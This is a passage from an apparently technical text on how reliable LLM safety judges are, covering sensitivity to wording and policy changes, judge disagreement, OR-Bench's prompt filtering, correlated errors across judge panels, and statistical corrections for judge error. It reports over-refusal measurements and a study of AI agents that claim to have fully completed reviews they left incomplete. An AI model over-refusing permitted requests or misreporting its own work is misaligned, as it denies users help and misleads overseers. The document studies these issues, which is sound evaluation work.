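Layout can also affect a judge's label. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND tested changes such as extra spaces and blank lines. On HarmBench items, four judges gave the expected label 50% to 62% of the time after layout changes and 72% after paraphrasing. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than layout changes did. These averages are rough because the study used only about ten items from each benchmark. The judges also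 gave the expected label only 68% of the time on repeated copies of unaltered HarmBench answers, so layout can't explain most of the errors.

### What better instructions can fix

Changing the grading instructions removed most of GPT-4o-mini's weakness. In their first instructions, Zhou and colleagues warned the judge that an answer can open with a refusal and still be unsafe. In a shorter version, they told it to ignore tone and framing and grade only whether the answer contained specific, usable harmful content. The share of changed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

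Judges can also react to changes in the instructions that shouldn't matter. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning and had judges apply both versions to records of AI agents at work. Three annotators confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts, beyond those that changed when it judged the same record again. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model tested, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than on a repeat run. Weng and colleagues still class 31% of its changes as unreasonable because they were in clear cases, but ordinary inconsistency between runs could have produced them.

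The judges did respond when the policy's meaning changed. Replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, which Goldfarb-Tarrant co-wrote, found that judges adapted much less when a new policy contradicted what they had probably learned in training. One such policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed only about 5% on average.

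The same judges were about as accurate with no safety policy at all as with the standard one. A judge can therefore match human labels without following the benchmark's policy, if its default safety judgments resemble that policy. When the researchers called the two classes "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well to the new policies. A team with unusual rules should test its judge on cases where those rules and common practice lead to different labels.

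### Judges that disagree about what is safe

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges the same six yes-or-no questions about each answer from GPT-4o-mini. Of the prompts it answered, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people, and another 56 concerned violence and other obvious harms.

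The table shows agreement among the judges in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works for more than two raters.

| Question about the answer | Advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a refusal? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
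| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it respond to cultural cues? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on the safety of advice 74% of the time, yet alpha was slightly below zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, and the other judges mostly disagreed. If five judges always said "safe" and the sixth always said "unsafe", 10 of the 15 pairs (67%) would still agree. A majority vote would overrule Claude every time. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether Claude was too strict or the others too lenient.

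Some judges also changed their verdicts when the same advice was reworded. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each piece of advice in ten ways, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two versions of the same advice the same safety verdict 78% of the time. Not every change in verdict was a mistake, because some versions were deliberately more cautious or confident, which can affect how safe the advice is. Gemini was more clearly inconsistent when it called a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe although it lacked them too.

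GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent across languages only because it gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict. It had also written all the advice, so self-preference may have influenced its verdicts.

### Answers that promise help and give none

A judge can miss harmful content in an answer that includes a token refusal, and can label a harmless answer harmful because it agrees to help. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested for these and other errors. They count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the request and would be of real use. For each harmful prompt, they collected four harmful answers and eight others: three safe, three irrelevant, one that repeats the prompt and one that agrees to help and then stops.

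A judge earns credit on each prompt by rating the harmful answers above the rest:

score = 0.5 × S × (1 + U)

S is 1 if the lowest-rated harmful answer is rated above every safe one, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if that answer is also rated above every irrelevant or useless one, 0.5 if it ties with the highest-rated of them, and 0 if it is rated lower. A yes-or-no judge that flags all four harmful answers but also flags the empty promise therefore scores 0.75.

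The best existing set of judge instructions, from StrongREJECT, scored 0.750 on average with GPT-4o as the judge. JailbreakBench's instructions, which scored 0.730, tell the judge to treat an empty promise as safe. GPT-4o went against this instruction and gave such answers an average harm rating of 0.961 out of 1, although a test of a model's willingness to help could reasonably count them as failures.

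A simple measure of word overlap did better than any of these judges. ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in a reference answer that also appear in the answer under test, scored 0.823. An empty promise contains few words, so it overlaps little with a full harmful answer. But the method can't easily replace a judge, because it needs a harmful reference answer for every prompt, and ranking answers to one prompt doesn't provide the cutoff needed to calculate a refusal rate.

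The scoring is also strict for yes-or-no classifiers, which get no credit for a prompt if they miss any of its four harmful answers. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers, with independent errors, would catch all four on only 66% of prompts. HarmBench's classifier scored 0.436.

Yang and colleagues then wrote clearer instructions based on their three criteria, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.786. They also trained a small open model on 300 examples, partly labelled by word overlap, and it reached 0.896. Part of the gain arose because the same criteria shaped both the classifier's instructions and the benchmark. On HarmBench's human-labelled validation set, the new classifier agreed with people 82.9% of the time and HarmBench's own classifier 82.5%, so comparing the two only on agreement with people would have shown almost no difference.

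## Checks used when no outside raters take part

In most of these experiments, researchers could catch a judge's mistakes because people had labelled the answers. A team without outside raters needs other checks. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) used several such checks in *OR-Bench*, a set of 80,000 prompts for measuring over-refusal. The prompts are supposed to be harmless but sound risky enough for a model to refuse. A language model wrote them, and a judge panel decided which to keep.

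### How OR-Bench chose its prompts

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, 20 at a time. It then rewrote each request as five prompts that should sound harmful but have harmless answers. One of the examples that guided it changed a question about breaking into a house into a question from someone who had lost their own keys.

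GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the rewrites, and the team kept those that at least two of the three classified as safe. The judges could reject a safe prompt over a single word, such as "illegal" in a question about which kinds of stock trading are illegal, so the team checked the rejected prompts again. A Mistral model without safety moderation answered them, and if the panel judged an answer safe, the team added the prompt to the benchmark. This step corrects false alarms, but it could also let in a harmful prompt that Mistral answered vaguely.

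Cui and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it as too conservative. It agreed with Llama on 56% of prompts and with Gemini on 53%, whereas GPT-4 agreed with each of them on more than 80%. The low agreement shows that Claude applied a different threshold for harm, but not which threshold was right. Claude 3 Opus later refused 9.0% of the 80,000 prompts. The benchmark counts all those refusals as mistakes, including any on prompts that Claude would have labelled harmful as a judge.

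### A panel that helped to set its own answer key

To justify using models, Cui and colleagues compared the panel with people on 100 of the rewritten prompts. Three hired workers, one of the paper's authors and the panel each labelled all 100. The published percentages work back to these counts:

| Labeller | Harmless prompts labelled harmful (of 75) | Harmful prompts labelled harmless (of 25) | Correct |
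|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| Worker 2 | 17 | 5 | 78% |
| Worker 3 | 21 | 8 | 71% |
| Author | 4 | 2 | 94% |
| Panel | 3 | 4 | 93% |

The main text presents this as a comparison with human experts, a term it uses for the authors and other researchers who know the guidelines well. But the correct label was the majority of the five labels in the table, not one set by a separate group of experts. The panel supplied one of those five labels, so it helped decide the answers it was scored against.

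That vote mattered because the workers often disagreed, with an agreement rate of only 43%. If this means that all three gave the same label to 43 prompts, they split two to one on the other 57, where the author and the panel decided the label whenever they agreed. The scores then imply that on 19 prompts the author and the panel sided with one worker and outvoted the other two. With the workers' majority as the standard, the panel would have scored 74% instead of 93%.

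In the comparison, the panel labelled prompts much as an author did, agreeing on at least 87 of the 100. The workers were more cautious, calling between 37 and 40 prompts harmful, while the panel called 24 harmful. Cui and colleagues think the workers lacked the necessary knowledge. That seems fair for their example, a question about controversial ways to get rich quickly, which the workers considered illegal although day trading would be a legal answer. On other prompts the workers may have had a stricter idea of harm, and a vote can't show which explanation is right.

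### How many harmful prompts got through

The panel passed 4 of the 25 harmful prompts (16%) and rejected 3 of the 75 harmless ones (4%). Cui and colleagues use these rates to estimate how many harmful prompts remain in the benchmark. If p is the share of harmful prompts before filtering:

harmful share after filtering = (p × 0.16) / (p × 0.16 + (1 − p) × 0.96)

If 100 of every 1,000 rewrites are harmful, the panel passes 16 of them and 864 of the 900 harmless ones. The harmful share of the 880 accepted prompts is then 1.8%, or about 1,450 of the 80,000. If 20% of the rewrites are harmful, the harmful share is 4%, or 3,200 prompts.

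The paper puts the share of harmful prompts before filtering below 10%, but two of its figures suggest a higher share. In the random sample of 100, the majority labelled 25 prompts harmful. At that rate, 5.3% of the prompts left after filtering would be harmful. The size of the benchmark also fits a higher share. Rewriting 2,000 requests in each of ten categories five times gives 100,000 prompts, and about 80,000 survived. With these error rates, the panel would accept 88% of the rewrites if 10% were harmful and 80% if 20% were. The estimate from benchmark size is rough, because some of the missing prompts may have been duplicates and the rescue step restored some that had been rejected. The 16% error rate is also uncertain because it rests on four prompts.

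An error of 1.8% is larger than some models' scores. A model that answered every harmless prompt and refused every harmful one would appear to over-refuse 1.8% of the time. Mistral Large scored 1.4% and a late version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.9%. If the error estimate is right, both must have answered some harmful prompts to score that low. That version of GPT-3.5 answered 37.9% of the separate set of harmful prompts that comes with the benchmark.

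### Why the hard subset is more exposed

Newer models refuse so few of the 80,000 prompts that the team also made a harder subset of 1,319 prompts, each refused by at least three large models. Models refuse harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones. Llama 3 70B, for example, refused 2.2% of the full benchmark but 78.7% of the separate harmful set, about 36 times as much. Harmful prompts that the panel mislabelled as harmless are therefore more likely than harmless ones to end up in the hard subset. If they made up 1.8% of the full benchmark and were 20 times as likely as harmless prompts to draw three refusals, they would make up 27% of the hard subset.

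An appendix reports that two independent experts reviewed all 1,319 prompts, and at least one of them flagged 38 (2.9%). Cui and colleagues re-examined these, considered most of them difficult but safe and about nine debatable, and removed none. The experts agreed on just over 97% of the prompts. This is weak evidence that their judgements matched, because they flagged so few prompts that agreement would have been 97.1% even if they had never flagged the same one.

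People outside the project gave a very different answer. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to label a random tenth of the hard subset. By majority vote, the volunteers judged about half of these prompts toxic, and they split almost evenly on nearly a third. On average, 53% of volunteers called a prompt from the hard subset toxic, compared with 17% for XSTest's safe prompts. Agreement among the volunteers across the whole study was moderate (kappa 0.55).

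Part of the gap between 2.9% and one half comes from the use of different criteria. Under OR-Bench's definition, a model should answer a prompt if a safe and useful answer is possible, while the volunteers judged whether the prompt itself was toxic. A prompt can sound toxic and still have a safe answer. Zhang and colleagues were also presenting a rival benchmark, so they had an interest in finding faults.

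The choice of standard greatly affects scores, though. On OR-Bench's hard subset, where every refusal counts as over-refusal, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused 80.0% of prompts. By the volunteers' labels, the same model over-refused only 32% of the sampled prompts, because the volunteers considered many of the refused prompts to be toxic.

In 2026, Beyer and colleagues argued that OR-Bench's ambiguous, dual-use prompts are a poor basis for comparing models from different companies, because many look like common jailbreaks. Cui and colleagues, who created OR-Bench, acknowledge that some prompts may be harmful or debatable. They kept the debatable ones partly to encourage discussion, and they cite guidelines from OpenAI, Google and Meta under which models should help when a safe answer exists.

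*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) examined the internal activity of two open models and found that the hard subset lies closer to harmful prompts, while the full benchmark lies closer to harmless ones. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the same pattern would appear whether the hard prompts only sound harmful or really are harmful. Some later users have gone back to human filtering. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of a training method, used 962 OR-Bench prompts that had passed a manual check.

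### What a majority vote assumes

OR-Bench used three judges so that no single model's bias would decide a label. How much a vote helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges mislabels 10% of prompts, independently of the others. The vote is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three judges are each wrong on 10% of prompts and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of prompts. If the judges always err on the same prompts, the vote is wrong on 10%, and the second and third judges add nothing. The vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. If exactly two judges are wrong whenever any judge is, the vote is wrong on 15% of prompts.

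Agreement between judges doesn't show which case applies. Two independent judges that each err on 10% of prompts agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which almost exactly matches the figures for GPT-4 and its two partners. But any two of three judges that each err on 20% of prompts also agree 82% of the time if all three share one verdict on 44% of prompts and judge the rest independently. Their majority vote is then wrong on about 15% of prompts.

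The estimate of 1.8% doesn't assume independence, because Cui and colleagues measured the error rates of the panel as a whole. But it depends on the answer key, so it could miss mistakes that the panel shared with the author.

### Evidence that models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For another 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a third test, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched, and their errors were also correlated.

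Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company and, where known, architecture. The researchers then used some of the most accurate models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

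The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to safety labels. Two judges that both get a four-option question wrong can choose different wrong answers, but a harmful-or-harmless label has only one wrong answer, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. For a safety panel, the important measure is how often judges are wrong about the same prompts.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between two models with a variant of kappa. Its observed agreement accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Its chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would reach, so two good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. When the team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers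 in its group, similarity rose with accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). They warn that growing similarity between models could undermine judge panels.

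Work from 2026 tested panels directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority of 100 human labels per item. To count how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used the same correction that Kaur applied to repetitive prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391:

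9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel of nine judges labelled 72.0% of the items correctly, and its best member labelled 71.8% correctly. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of 1,000 items, 9.1% of the labels were wrong.

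*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included stronger judges and safety data. The judges chose the better answer in each of 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training.

| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 65% | 69.0% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 65.3% | 0.32 |
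| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 0.60 |
| Six commercial and five open models | 67% | 71.3% | 0.25 |

The three judges from different companies shared more of their mistakes than the three from Google, and their vote was less accurate than their average member. The gap is about nine pairs, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that voting helped. Adding five weaker open models to the six commercial ones raised the accuracy of the vote from 67.3% to 71.3%, probably because the weaker models made different mistakes. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a more general dataset, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges were slightly more accurate together (93.3%) than individually on average (92%).

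Judges can make the same mistakes even when they work in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against rubrics, and the researchers compared these scores with human ones.

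One check compared the 84 errors about which a decision model called Jev was most confident with three ordinary judges' scores for the same items. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Juries that took the middle score were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

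All these studies count any disagreement with the reference label as an error, so when a label is wrong, good judges appear to make the same mistake. This matters most when judges are accurate. If three judges disagree with 8% of the labels and half of those labels are wrong, half of the judges' recorded errors are shared correct answers. Disagreement among human raters has a similar effect. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed on. The correlations may therefore exaggerate how often judges share real mistakes, but it is still unsafe to treat three matching labels as three independent pieces of evidence.

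### A judge from a different developer

Some teams use a second judge to check the first judge's labels rather than to vote on the final label. For *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), GPT-4o sorted answers into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 270 of the same answers. The two models agreed on 95.2% of those 270, with a kappa of 0.90.

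Comparing two judges' labels can catch one model's quirks, such as misreading a refusal style or preferring its own text. It works well for refusals because they are fairly easy to recognise. Judges in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues also agreed closely on refusals to obviously harmful requests, but hardly at all on whether professional advice was safe. High agreement between two judges on refusals is therefore no reason to trust their labels on harm.

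The agreement figure also leaves out some of the 270 answers, because Claude's safety measures blocked the judgement. The missing answers probably contain the most alarming text, as do the items that the judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* declined to label, so the check mainly covers the easier cases.

Disagreement between judges is often more useful than agreement because it shows a team which items a person should read, as it did for Thomas and colleagues. It doesn't reveal mistakes that both judges make, which Hossain and colleagues found were common even among judges from three companies.

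### Moderation classifiers

Moderation classifiers such as Llama Guard suit large datasets because they cost little to run and label disturbing text without refusals. They can detect the kinds of explicit content they were trained on, but they may miss harms that fall outside their fixed categories or depend on context. Cui and colleagues decided against OpenAI's moderation tool partly because it had no categories for illegal or unethical activities.

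*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges with human labels on 11,100 answers, most of them responses to jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of about zero, so it agreed with people no more than chance would predict. Two versions of Google's ShieldGemma scored 0.05 and 0.35. GPT-4o scored 0.76, but cost about 75 times as much as Llama Guard.

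GPT-4o's figure may be too high. People reviewed a label again if any two of its three scores, from the first human rater, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek judge, differed by more than two points. The reviewers didn't see the models' scores, but human mistakes that matched both models got no second review. The classifiers' low scores may also be specific to this dataset, because its 100 harmful goals might not fit their categories well. Llama Guard 3 still performed well when Eiras and colleagues rewrote harmful answers as stories.

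Classifiers are especially poorly suited to checking over-refusal prompts. The benchmark needs harmless requests that sound harmful, and a classifier that reacts to alarming words will reject the most useful ones. If the team keeps only the prompts that the classifier passes, the test may be too easy.

### Repeated labelling

A team can also check a judge without human labels by asking it for the same label several times. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used this check on 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete. Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times per case whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. It gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 cases (91.1%), and a single verdict matched the majority verdict 97.7% of the time.

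The repetition also showed where the instructions were hardest to apply. In 43 of the other 69 cases, the judge switched between "left out" and "claimed to have covered everything". Someone writing a safety rubric could also use repetition to find a vague boundary between two labels.

Other judging tasks are less stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges compared two answers at a time on 29 tasks. On average, it took 11 repetitions for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50. Three repetitions may therefore be too few when the two answers are close in quality.

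A judge can give the same label every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for consistency between runs, yet both clearly favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, compared with close to 50% for an unbiased judge. Repeating the question in the same form can't reveal this bias, but swapping the answers does. Similarly, a judge that labels the wedding question "harmful" because of the word "shoot" will probably do so all eight times it is asked.

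### Review by the authors

Authors know what a prompt was meant to test and can spot problems that models overlook, such as a question that makes no sense or a rewrite that was meant to be harmless but kept the original's harmful purpose. They can also change the instructions once they see a pattern. But their review has three weaknesses as a check on labels.

Authors who check their own benchmark apply their own definition of harm. The reviewers of OR-Bench's hard subset flagged 2.9% of it, while outside volunteers objected to about half of it. Much of that gap came from different ideas of what makes a prompt harmful, so more careful reviewing wouldn't have closed it.

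Authors also tend to know the expected answer, as SALAD-Bench's reviewers did. Anyone who reviews a set of prompts called "safe" knows which label the panel gave. A team can make this less likely by hiding the labels and mixing accepted and rejected prompts in random order.

A review of accepted prompts can't find good prompts that the panel rejected. *OVERT* (2025), an over-refusal benchmark for models that make images, had people read 200 prompts that Gemini had labelled unsafe, and they considered nine of them (4.5%) safe. In OR-Bench, the panel wrongly rejected 3 of the 75 harmless prompts in the test sample. If that rate held for all the rewrites, the filter removed more than 3,000 harmless prompts before the rescue step. Those were probably among the most alarming in tone, which are the prompts an over-refusal test needs most.

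## What a small hand-checked sample can establish

People can rarely read a whole benchmark, so they check a sample of it. How much they learn about the unread items depends on the sample's size and on how they chose it.

### How many items to check

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 labels, drawn at random from a large benchmark, and finds no mistakes. Some of the unread labels could still be wrong. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no mistakes among n labels is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

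upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a hand check of 100 randomly chosen labels finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 3.0%, so a benchmark of 10,000 prompts could still contain about 300 wrong labels. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit, so it is about 6% for 50 error-free labels and 1% for 300.

If the reviewer finds mistakes, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for the true error rate. For 5 errors in 100, the 95% interval is 1.6% to 11.3%. At a true rate of 1.6%, a sample of 100 would have a 2.5% chance of containing five or more errors, and at 11.3% it would have the same chance of containing five or fewer. For SALAD-Bench, about 15 of the 458 sampled questions were harmless, which gives a range of 400 to 1,100 harmless questions in the full set if the sample was random.

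The same method applies to a model's score. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 jailbreak attempts succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. Such ranges assume independent items, so near-duplicates make them too narrow. Beyer and colleagues also found that key results of a 2024 study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone.

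### Which items to check

A team should draw the sample at random within each harm category, so that small categories aren't left out by chance. It then has to weight the results by the size of each category:

overall error rate = sum of (category's share of the benchmark × error rate in that category's sample)

If 90% of a benchmark's prompts concern fraud and 10% concern self-harm, and 2% of the fraud labels and 20% of the self-harm labels are wrong, the overall error rate is 3.8%. A plain average of the two rates would give 11%. A sample large enough for the whole benchmark may be far too small for its parts. If 100 checked labels are spread evenly over ten categories, each category has only ten, and even if all ten are correct, the category's error rate could still be 26%.

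The sample should include rejected items too, because filters such as OR-Bench's discard some good prompts. Suppose a judge screens 1,000 prompts for an over-refusal test, accepting 900 as harmless and rejecting 100 as harmful. A reviewer reads 50 from each group and finds one harmful prompt among the accepted ones and 15 harmless prompts among the rejected ones.

Weighting also changes the estimate of how many harmful prompts the judge caught. The sample suggests that about 18 of the 900 accepted prompts and 70 of the 100 rejected ones are harmful, so the judge caught about 70 of 88, or 80%. The unweighted sample counts would give 35 of 36, or 97%.

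### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

The share of unsafe answers that a judge flags is its sensitivity, and the share of safe answers that it passes is its specificity. Together they determine what the judge reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The part before the plus sign is the unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the rest is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this equation into a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

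true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OR-Bench's panel has a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.96. If a judge with those figures flags 10% of answers as unsafe, the corrected rate is 0.06 / 0.8, or 7.5%. The raw rate is too high because the judge wrongly flags safe answers that make up 3.7% of the total and misses unsafe ones that make up only 1.2%.

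The corrected figure carries extra uncertainty, because the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from hand labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged answers and t is the corrected rate. The specificity, q₀, comes from m₀ answers that people labelled safe, and the sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ that they labelled unsafe. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side.

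If the judge graded 1,000 answers and people had labelled 75 safe and 25 unsafe ones, the interval around 7.5% would run from 0% to about 13%, after Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples. Four times as many hand labels would narrow it to about 4% to 11%. Having the judge grade more answers would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from using the 75 safe answers to estimate specificity. When harm is rare, a small error in specificity changes the result a lot. For these figures, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the hand labels gives about 4.5 safe answers for every unsafe one.

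A team could also ignore the judge and count the unsafe answers in a random hand-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than this count, assuming that the judge's labels are free and unlimited. Their formula implies that if 10% of answers are unsafe, a judge that recognises safe and unsafe answers equally well must be right about 93% of the time for the correction to be more precise. For the judge in the worked example, the two methods are about equally precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough for the correction to beat plain counting. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

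Some judges are so inaccurate that a small change in the observed unsafe rate produces a large change in the corrected rate. The judge panel in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so it would flag about 38% of a perfectly safe model's answers. With those error rates, an observed 40% corrects to 4.6% and an observed 45% to 15.5%. The benchmark's designers accepted the false alarms to keep misses low, and they warn against treating the raw rates as precise.

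*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction under better conditions. GPT-5.4 decided whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar, and a hand check of 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this assumes the error rates are the same across the full set.

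### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

That assumption matters most when a team compares models. Take two models that each give unsafe answers 10% of the time, and a judge that catches 84% of them. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of one model's safe answers and 10% of the other's, their scores are:

0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 12.0%

0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17.4%

The scores of two equally safe models now differ by 5.4 points. A larger test wouldn't remove the gap. Correcting both scores with a specificity of 0.96 gives rates of 10% and 16.75%, which widens the gap to 6.75 points because the formula divides it by 0.8.

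Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which such errors reversed a result. Two judges graded answers to biology exam questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judges' raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. Correcting the grades with one set of error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the 95% intervals excluded the true difference.

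Fiedler could detect the reversal because exam questions have known answers. A safety team would need hand labels for each model it compares. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, along with the difference between models and an interval for that difference. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates between models, but sharing them can still mislead when the interval includes zero. This happened on mathematics questions, where the shared correction produced a confident difference between two models with almost identical accuracy.

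*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses 600 hand-labelled answers to break down its judge's errors by tested model and type of harm. It calls the breakdown preliminary, and splitting the sample leaves fewer answers for each estimate.

Simulating random mistakes can't replace checking labels by hand. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, randomly flipped labels in 1,000 simulations and found that the ranking of models barely changed. It acknowledges that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Random flips mostly affect all models alike, so they don't test for a bias against one model, like that of the judge in the example above.

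### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for any study with a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. In a safety test, the judge labels a large set of one model's answers. People and the judge then both label a smaller random set from the same model. The difference between their rates on the smaller set shows how far to adjust the judge's rate on the large one:

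estimate = λ × G + (H − λ × g)

G is the share of the large set that the judge calls unsafe. On the smaller set, H is the share people call unsafe and g is the share the judge calls unsafe. The weight λ (lambda) controls how much the judge's labels count. At 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at 1 it applies the full adjustment. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the weight and a way to choose it automatically from the data.

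For example, a judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, people call 19 unsafe (9.5%) and the judge flags 26 (13%), including 16 of those 19. The results for three weights are:

| λ | Estimated unsafe rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 9.5% | ±4.1 points |
| 0.6 | 8.9% | ±3.0 points |
| 1 | 8.5% | ±3.6 points |

With these numbers, the best weight is about 0.6, which makes the 200 hand labels as informative as about 370 would be without the judge. That helps, but the judge's 10,000 labels are still far less informative than 10,000 human ones. A more accurate judge would help more. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the hand labels.

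The hand-labelled answers must come from the same mix as the large set. If half of them came from an unusually difficult harm category, the adjustment would be wrong for the rest. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works when the share of unsafe answers differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A team that can label a random sample for every model is usually better off with prediction-powered inference. If it has to reuse old hand labels, it needs the older correction and evidence that the judge's error rates are the same across models.

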